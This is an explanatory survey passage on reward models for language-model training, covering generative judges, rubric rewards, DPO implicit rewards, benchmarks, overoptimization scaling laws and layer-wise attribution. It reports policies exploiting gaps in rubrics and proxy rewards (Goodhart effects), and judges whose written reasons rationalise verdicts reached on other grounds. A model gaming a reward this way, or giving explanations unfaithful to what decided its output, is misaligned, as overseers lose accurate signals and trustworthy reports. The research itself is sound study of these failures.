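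*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge from DeepSeek that can rate any number of answers at once. It writes new principles to suit each question, whereas Constitutional AI used a fixed list. It then critiques the answers against those principles and rates each answer from 1 to 10.

Its training also has two stages, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team sampled several judgements for each question, discarded the wrong ones, and dropped questions on which every judgement was right. They fine-tuned the judge on the rest, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 when it rated the best answer highest and −1 otherwise. For some of the fine-tuning data, the team told the judge which answer was best. The judge then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

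The trained judge averaged 69.9 across the benchmarks, and 67.5 when it didn't write principles. The quality of the principles matters too. An untrained Gemma model judged 59.1% of difficult chat pairs correctly with no principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with a filtered set from GPT-4o. The 68.0% figure may be inflated, because the filter kept principles that had already led to correct verdicts.

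### What extra computation buys

A single-score network returns the same number each time it reads an answer, so running it again adds nothing. A generative judge can write something different on each run. DeepSeek's judge adds up answer i's ratings over k runs:

S_i = S_i,1 + S_i,2 + … + S_i,k.

If three runs rate answer A at 7, 8 and 6 and answer B at 7, 6 and 6, the totals are 21 and 19, so A wins. The first run alone would have given a tie. The team also trained a second reward model, which gives an ordinary single score, to predict whether a written judgement is correct. They use its scores to discard the lower-scoring half of the judgements before adding up the ratings.

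| Average benchmark accuracy | 1 run | 8 runs | 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's judge | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| The same, with filtering | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Written critique followed by a reward head | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |

Most of the improvement comes from the first eight runs. The critique model with a reward head gains little from repeated runs because its scores hardly vary, even when its critiques do. The best results rely on the filter, which is itself a single-score network and outputs only a score, with no explanation of why one judgement is more trustworthy than another.

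The team also trained a plain Bradley–Terry model on compatible data. It averaged 68.6 in one pass, slightly more than a single sampled judgement. On tasks with checkable answers it scored 66.7, while the written judge scored 63.2 even with 32 runs and the filter. But on another benchmark the Bradley–Terry model scored 57.9, compared with 70.3 for the filtered judge.

Longer judgements can also help. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter judge with length limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and its accuracy improved as the limit rose. However, DeepSeek's team found that DeepSeek-R1, a general model that reasons at length, did worse on 300 test pairs than a smaller model fine-tuned for judging. Long reasoning may help mainly once a model has learned to judge, although the two teams used different models and tests.

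Better data can sometimes replace this computation. The largest RM-R1 judges have 32 billion parameters, and the best scores 83.9% on RM-Bench, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the second Skywork series scores 82.6% without generating any text. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a stronger judge from Alibaba's Qwen team, with reported scores of 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, both higher than the Skywork model's.

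### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can also fix the criteria before the policy answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each of about 20,000 medical questions its own checklist, with 7.5 criteria on average. A language model wrote each checklist from a reference answer. In one version of the method, a judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j,

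where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. The weight w_j is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. With a single criterion that compares the answer to a known solution, the formula becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The checklist has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, whose weights add up to 5.3. An answer could apply the formula and use the patient's data correctly but recommend the full 780. It would meet one essential and one important criterion and score 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32. Anyone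 can see which criteria it failed, but because the score is a weighted sum, an answer that could harm the patient still gets about a third of the full reward.

In a second version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one rating out of 10. This produced the best policies overall, at the cost of the exact breakdown. Gunjal and colleagues tested it on part of HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors:

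| What the judge saw during training | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |

A checklist or a reference answer alone raised the score by about eight points, and using both raised it by twelve. The importance labels did not help in a separate test, where the score was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. HealthBench grades with rubrics, so it may favour policies trained on rubrics, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions also rose.

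Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning even when the final answer is correct. But policies can exploit gaps in a rubric, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cautions that a higher rubric score does not always mean a better answer.

### Whether the written reasons determined the verdict

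When a program adds up yes-or-no answers on separate criteria, those answers determine the score, although a network still produces each one. In a free-form judgement, the reasons written before the verdict are not guaranteed to determine it. The verdict depends partly on them, but the judge can also attend directly to both of the answers it is comparing, so it could favour one for its layout and then write an argument about accuracy.

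Chen and colleagues say that RM-R1 follows its own criteria faithfully, but their evidence is a case study in which a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40% and marks one answer down for listing atypical symptoms, including vision loss. The verdict fits the criteria, but that does not prove that accuracy decided it. The criticism is also doubtful, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss.

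The Qwen team compared the reasons AI judges gave with those people gave. GPT-5 split human labellers' written explanations into separate points, and another model measured what share of these points appeared among a judge's five reasons. One task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right answer because it was labelled "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji, and its reasons matched none of the four human points. The larger o3 chose the same answer after checking the actual lengths, and its reasons matched three. Across the test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's match with human reasons was almost 50% lower. The best of 19 models matched about 40% of the human points.

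The team then trained one judge with a reward for correct verdicts and another with that reward multiplied by a score for matching the human reasons:

| | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human reasons | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| The same, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

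The two judges learned to choose the right answer about equally often during training, so a judge can become good at verdicts while its reasons get worse. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge's verdicts stopped matching its reasoning. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised JudgeBench accuracy from 75.7% to 82.0%. A policy trained with that judge also did better at creative writing, scoring 69.1% against 62.0%.

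A judge's explanation can match human reasons without being faithful, because the judge could list the points people care about but actually choose by length. Testing faithfulness requires changing something that might influence the judge and checking whether the explanation reflects that influence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) altered the labels attached to summaries and found that judges frequently rationalised. The study covered only summaries and reported no confidence intervals, so it does not establish how common the problem is.

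Training on the written reasons may not solve it either. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that reads only text cannot tell genuine reasoning from a justification added afterwards. The same limit applies to any process that grades a judge's explanations by reading them.

### A policy as its own reward model

Preference training does not need a separate reward model at all. Under the KL penalty, the best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability scaled according to its score. Written out in full, it is

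π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the penalised reward, r − β log(π/π₀), and averaging over the policy's own answers gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. The rearranged equation also shows that the best policy contains the reward it was trained on, apart from a term that depends only on the question.

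Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The policy can then train directly on preference pairs, with

r̂(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] and loss = −log σ( r̂_chosen − r̂_rejected ).

The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer four times as likely as under the starting model and the rejected answer half as likely. Their implicit rewards are then 0.14 and −0.07, which gives a 55% predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The reward depends only on the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two models, so a very improbable answer can still have a high reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions,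 this form can represent any reward function that the Bradley–Terry model can learn, up to a term that depends only on the question. Any two models define such a reward, and Christian and colleagues use this to compare base models.

The implicit reward, like the KL penalty, is a sum with one term per token (*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). These terms show more precisely than a single final score which parts of the text raised or lowered the reward. They can show that a wrong date lowered it, for instance, but not whether the network represented the date as an error or just as an unusual token. There is also no reward head, so there is no single direction to examine.

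### Where implicit rewards generalise worse or better

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones, which come from a reward head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated why by training both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same general preference data. The implicit versions usually ranked answers less accurately on data similar to the training data and on paraphrased or translated answers. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differed from the training data in subject.

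One suggested explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The team tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model could not produce any valid cycles, but it told valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

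Razin and colleagues instead trace the difference to individual tokens. A reward head computes its score from a hidden state, which may be similar for two phrasings of the same answer, so raising the score of one tends to raise the other. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the exact tokens. If training makes "glad" more likely at some point in an answer, "happy" may become less likely there, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Increasing one answer's reward can therefore leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. Judges whose reward is the probability of answering "Yes" when asked if an answer is good behaved like the explicit models, although they use the vocabulary output layer, as implicit reward models do.

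## How accurate reward models are and what happens when they are optimised

The simplest way to test a reward model's accuracy is to use preference pairs held back from training, and most of the early experiments did this. These pairs have the same judges and the same style of answer as the training pairs. If the judges were biased towards long answers, a reward model that learned the same bias would do better on the test. Researchers have therefore also built benchmarks in which they control how the wrong answers differ from the right ones.

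### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object in *RM-Bench* that benchmarks such as *RewardBench* (2024) often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then do well just by recognising the strong model's style.

In RM-Bench, both answers usually come from the same model, GPT-4o, and the wrong one contains a subtle error. For a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the right answer says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the right answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

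The benchmark has 1,327 prompts about chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt, and guessing gets half of them right. Three scores summarise the results:

- **Normal** covers the three pairs in which both answers have the same style.
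- **Easy** covers the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Hard** covers the three in which the wrong answer has it. In the chat prompts, short right answers average 40 tokens and formatted wrong ones 489.

The best model overall in 2024, an early Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. On Hard mathematics pairs it scored 28.4%, well below chance. Scores have risen a great deal since. In a comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a Llama-based model from the second Skywork series has the highest average, 96.0%, and scores 93.5% on Hard. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in that series scores 70.1% on Hard, and the smallest model scores 54.8%.

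A model that scores well on Hard may still be influenced by style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the models tested in 2024, scored 69.4% on Hard but 57.5% on Easy. A preference for short, plain answers would produce this gap.

In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues compared implicit rewards with reward heads on four preference datasets. The implicit rewards were more accurate each time, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Razin and colleagues usually found the opposite, except on mathematics and code. Those are two of RM-Bench's four subjects, so the results may not conflict.

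### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them written by chatbot users and not published before. In five of its six subjects, the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This is a stricter test than comparing a single pair, because a model that independently got each of the three comparisons right 90% of the time would get the item right 73% of the time.

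The sixth subject, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers. The spread matters because a policy trained with a reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would learn to stop saying "green".

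The best model Malik and colleagues tested in 2025, from the second Skywork series, averaged 84.1% on the benchmark. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers, 96.7% on safety and 77.6% on mathematics, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model still led the benchmark's public ranking.

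### Comparing these scores with human agreement

The top benchmark scores are well above the 63% to 73% agreement found among labellers in the early experiments, but the two figures measure different things. Most items in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 have a correct answer that can be verified by tests, known solutions or careful checking, while comparisons in human preference data often have none.

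Reward models score lower when they have to predict what people prefer. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scores 82.6% on RM-Bench gets 70.6% on the human preference test in PPE, a benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Diffusion Reward Models* that judges took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements of each pair, when asked which answer was better overall. When asked which was more harmless, they agreed completely on 87.1%. In another dataset, where people rated single answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, 24.3% of answers received both low and high ratings. The highest accuracy a reward model can reach therefore depends on what the judges were asked. An accuracy of 75% might be close to that limit for overall preference but would be well below it for harmlessness.

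### A reward model in place of the human

Accuracy measures how well a reward model scores a fixed set of answers. Training keeps changing a policy's answers to raise their scores, and at some point the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

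Tracing the rise and fall takes more labels than anyone can afford to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a model stand in for the human. Their "gold" reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and its score counted as the true quality of an answer. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of them, always preferring the answer it scored higher.
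2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.
4. They measured the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

They expressed the distance moved as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

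best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods, but in both formulas α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

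### Finding the peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is a gold score of 0.80 at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold score so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
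|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

In this example, 16 samples give most of the available gain, and 60,000 give about the same gain as four. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly afterwards.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and repeating a small dataset four times did not help. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so one KL limit cannot suit both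 methods. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence and acted like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Results on single questions are much less regular than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge. The gold model's scores are evidently flawed too, and the experiment does not measure how far they depart from what people want.

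### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy explains only part of the curve. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score two points above average are then, on average, one point above average in true quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore improves quality by less than it raises the score, but it does not make the answers worse on average.

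Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. This explanation fits their finding that β shrinks as the proxy grows, but they did not test it directly.

### Later work on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall in the gold score.

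Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the highest true gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so even perfect use of the data cannot beat that limit.

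Tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, the √(log M) rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A rule based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, while one based on √M explained only 80.3%. If the gain is strictly proportional to √(log M), increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 40%.

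The theory also implies that the KL limit should grow in proportion to log M, so doubling the data justifies raising the limit by only about 0.7 nats. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, and nobody has yet checked the rule with a trained policy or with human labels.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it chooses answers in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven public tests. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

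A reward model's RewardBench 2 score is a poor guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. The RewardBench 2 paper used 17 reward models to train a version of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with PPO. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, as long as the reward model matched the policy in two respects.

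Lineage was the more important of these. When the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tulu 3, the trained policy was much worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models gave no improvement on the test tasks. Both starting models come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training, so even a fairly small mismatch can matter. Results were also worse when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

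Best-of-16 may be less sensitive to reward model errors because it picks among answers the starting policy already generates. PPO can move the policy towards answers that no benchmark contains.

Other evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed:

- Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and the quality of policies trained with PPO, against 0.21 for the original RewardBench. They had only four reward models, and neither figure is statistically significant.
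- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top reward models of 2024, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training.
- Wang and colleagues trained the same policy with three reward models. ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the three, at 66.5, but its policy did worst on a test of conversation. The order of the policies did match the reward models' averages over several benchmarks.

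The clearest mismatch between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the policies trained with it comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of short stories to reason before choosing the better story and others to give only the verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Yet policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight settings.

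With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training. An untrained reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 60.0% of test pairs, compared with 83.2% for the trained one. The policy trained with the untrained judge finished at 542.

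These results do not show that reasoning itself makes a worse training signal. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and the gold evaluator was a verdict-only model trained in the same way as the winning judges, so it may have favoured them. A smaller check with a different evaluator was inconclusive. But all the models came from the Qwen3 family, so a difference in model family cannot explain the gap between accuracy and policy quality here.

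### Ensembles, fresh labels and bounded rewards

Averaging several reward models helps when their errors differ. In the grid world used by McKinney and colleagues, some new policies trained on a single reward model earned almost no reward, while every new policy trained on the average of five reward models did at least as well as the original policy. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, averaging did not remove the errors that the reward models shared.

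A related method penalises uncertain scores. The reward model built by Wang and colleagues draws 32 possible scores for each answer. When choosing among 32 answers, ranking them by the mean score minus 0.4 standard deviations raised accuracy only from 57.6% to 57.8%. The spread of the scores was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. Leaving out the 30% of pairs with the least certain rankings raised accuracy on helpfulness from 80.8% to 88.1%.

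Fresh labels address the unfamiliar answers directly. In the Pong experiment, a policy trained without fresh labels learned only to keep the ball in play. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. They did not measure this gain, and the estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Fresh labels help only if they are used to update the reward model. Raychev and colleagues collected new answers from the policy throughout training but kept each judge fixed, and quality still fell.

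Bounded rewards limit what a policy can gain from an extreme score. If developers pass the score through the logistic function, a rise from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while a rise from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. The policy then has little incentive to pursue very high scores, whether or not those scores are accurate. The logistic function keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks with a single reward model. Fein and colleagues point out that neither bounded rewards nor ensembles can single out and remove one unwanted property.

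### What accuracy leaves out

An accuracy test, like the training loss, doesn't distinguish between the properties that can make w_r · (h_chosen − h_rejected) positive. RM-Bench varies length and formatting, so it can reveal a dependence on either, but it would miss a preference for confident wording if right and wrong answers sounded equally confident. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the highest-scoring model on RewardBench 2, and found biases involving length, overconfidence and agreement with the user.

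A score labelled "correctness" may not measure correctness. Liu and colleagues examined NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which rates correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness ratings clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety, where one answer refuses a request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the ratings of right and wrong answers largely overlapped. To find out what such a rating responds to, researchers have to change one property of an answer at a time or trace the score back through the network.

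## Where in the network the score is formed

The first attempts to interpret learned rewards used small networks trained on games, where researchers knew the true reward and could check their interpretations against it. Language reward models have a linear reward head, so researchers can use a more exact method and split the score into the amount each layer adds. These amounts are easy to compute, but a layer that adds nothing directly can still be essential to the score.

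### Reward networks for games

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward in simple games, then examined what the predictions depended on. They used the true reward as the training target instead of preference pairs, which should make the learned rewards more accurate than usual.

The study's main tool was the saliency map, which shows how much the predicted reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. In one game, an agent moves around an 11 × 11 grid and earns a point when it covers a goal block, which sits in one of two corners. The network received the images before and after each move. The true rule uses the earlier image to locate the goal, because the agent hides the block when it arrives. The saliency map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the later image.

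The researchers guessed that the network had instead learned to give 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. They tested this with images that could not occur in the game. The network gave about 1 when there was no goal block, about 0 when there were two and the agent had just reached one of them, and a large negative number when there were many.

Policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals. In that version, the network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else, which was enough to guide the policy. The rule would fail badly in a game with an object that removes the goal blocks, because the policy would learn to go to that object.

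In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predicted reward depended mostly on the score display. In Breakout it depended on the ball, because Breakout's score display updates one step too late to help. Hiding the Seaquest display made the predicted rewards much noisier, but a policy trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display visible, the two policies earned 712 and 1,746 points. The learned reward therefore did no worse relative to the true reward when its main cue was hidden.

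A saliency map shows what influences a reward model's output, which is a poor guide to how a policy trained on that model will behave. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the output but not the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes may change the output only slightly, but it changes which outcome the policy is trained to produce.

### Simplifying a reward before reading it

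Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, addressed this problem by searching for the simplest reward that leads to the same behaviour. They used a known transformation called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s of the game and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, except for the one belonging to the starting state, which the policy cannot affect. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. Jenner and Gleave trained Φ to make r′ as close to zero as possible on average, or to make it vary as little as possible from one step to the next.

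The method worked well on rewards that the researchers had complicated themselves. On a 10 × 10 grid, they added random shaping to a single reward at the goal, and the method recovered something close to the original. The rewards from networks trained on simulated preferences still looked noisy afterwards, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. In a task where a car must climb out of a valley, the learned rewards became much simpler but kept some noise. The method had removed all the shaping from the true reward in the same task, so the remaining noise probably reflects errors in what the network learned. One limitation is that two equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from, so policies trained on them may behave differently.

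A reward model for text scores a finished answer once, so there is no sequence of rewards to rearrange. The useful structure in the model is its reward head.

### Splitting the score among the layers

The final hidden state is a sum of layer outputs, so taking its dot product with the reward direction w_r gives

r = w_r · h_embed + Σ (w_r · attn_ℓ + w_r · mlp_ℓ) + b.

A model with 32 layers has 64 such components, plus the initial vector and the bias b. Each component's term is its attribution, and all the terms add up to the score. Suppose w_r is (2, −1, 0) and one MLP adds (0.5, 1, 7) to the hidden state. The MLP's attribution is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, even though later layers can use the 7 it added to the third coordinate.

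The rescaling just before the reward head complicates the sum because it divides the final hidden state by a measure of that state's size. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) fixed the divisor at the value it took when a language model processed a given text, which makes the attributions exact for that text. Nadaf instead treats the rescaling as part of w_r, leaves it out when reading intermediate layers, and reports that this makes little difference to the depths at which scores form.

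Nadaf calls the same projection, applied at every layer, the Reward Lens. At layer ℓ it computes w_r · h_ℓ + b, the score that the reward head would give if the network stopped there. For a preference pair, the relevant quantity is the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores at each layer.

Both methods measure only a component's direct effect on the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that such readings miss indirect effects, which pass through later layers. Measuring indirect effects requires intervening on the network. In activation patching, researchers run the network on the chosen answer but replace one component's output with the output it produced for the rejected answer. The later layers then recompute their outputs from the altered state, and the change in the score is the component's total effect. Ablation works the same way but replaces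 the component's output with zero, an average, or an output from unrelated text.

### A toy network with a backup

A network with three layers and two numbers in its hidden state shows how far the two measures can diverge. Write the state as (s, m), starting at (0, 0), and let w_r be (1, 0), so that the score is simply s. The layers do the following:

1. Layer 1 checks whether the answer is correct and, if it is, adds 1 to m.
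2. Layer 2 adds 4m to s.
3. Layer 3 adds max(0, 4m − s) to s, which fills in anything missing.

A correct answer scores 4 and an incorrect one scores 0. For the correct answer:

| Layer | Attribution | Score after removing the layer | Loss from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Layer 1 adds nothing to the score, but the later layers can't compute the score without its output. Layer 2 supplies the whole score, but if it is removed, layer 3 supplies the same amount. The rank correlation between how much each layer adds to the score and how much the score changes when that layer is removed is −0.5. Reading the score after each layer would show it forming at layer 2, although the network has already determined at layer 1 whether the answer is correct.

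Removing one layer at a time also hides the backup. Layer 3 looks irrelevant on both measures, and its role appears only when layers 2 and 3 are removed together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this idea to language models by first removing a main circuit and then looking for components that have become important.

Real language models compensate in this way. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the predicted word. Some later MLPs that normally lowered that word's score lowered it less once the attention layer's contribution was gone. For most prompts and layers, attribution was larger than the effect of ablation, and the two were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

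A network usually compensates only partly for a removed component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation for many late attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, but removing them still caused a small, noticeable loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that attribution also has a weakness, because it becomes less reliable further from the output.

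### Late formation in two reward models

Nadaf applied these methods to two reward models with 32 layers each: the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B and ArmoRM, which combines 19 ratings. The test pairs came from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity. For every pair, Nadaf recorded how far through the network the gap between the two answers first reached half its final size:

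| | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across pairs. A depth of 0.90 corresponds to roughly the 29th of Skywork's 32 layers.

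Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its several objectives. The measurement may also contribute, because ArmoRM's reward direction changes from prompt to prompt, while the library reads the hidden states along the plain average of the 19 rating directions. Correctness, where the depths vary most, also has the smallest final gap, and half of a very small gap is easy to cross by chance.

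Attribution also points to the end of the network. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten components with the largest attributions for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of the three main categories. In Skywork, the two or three MLPs before it were in the top ten almost as often. The top ten varied more in ArmoRM. For safety, its second most frequent component was the MLP of the 13th layer, appearing for 139 pairs.

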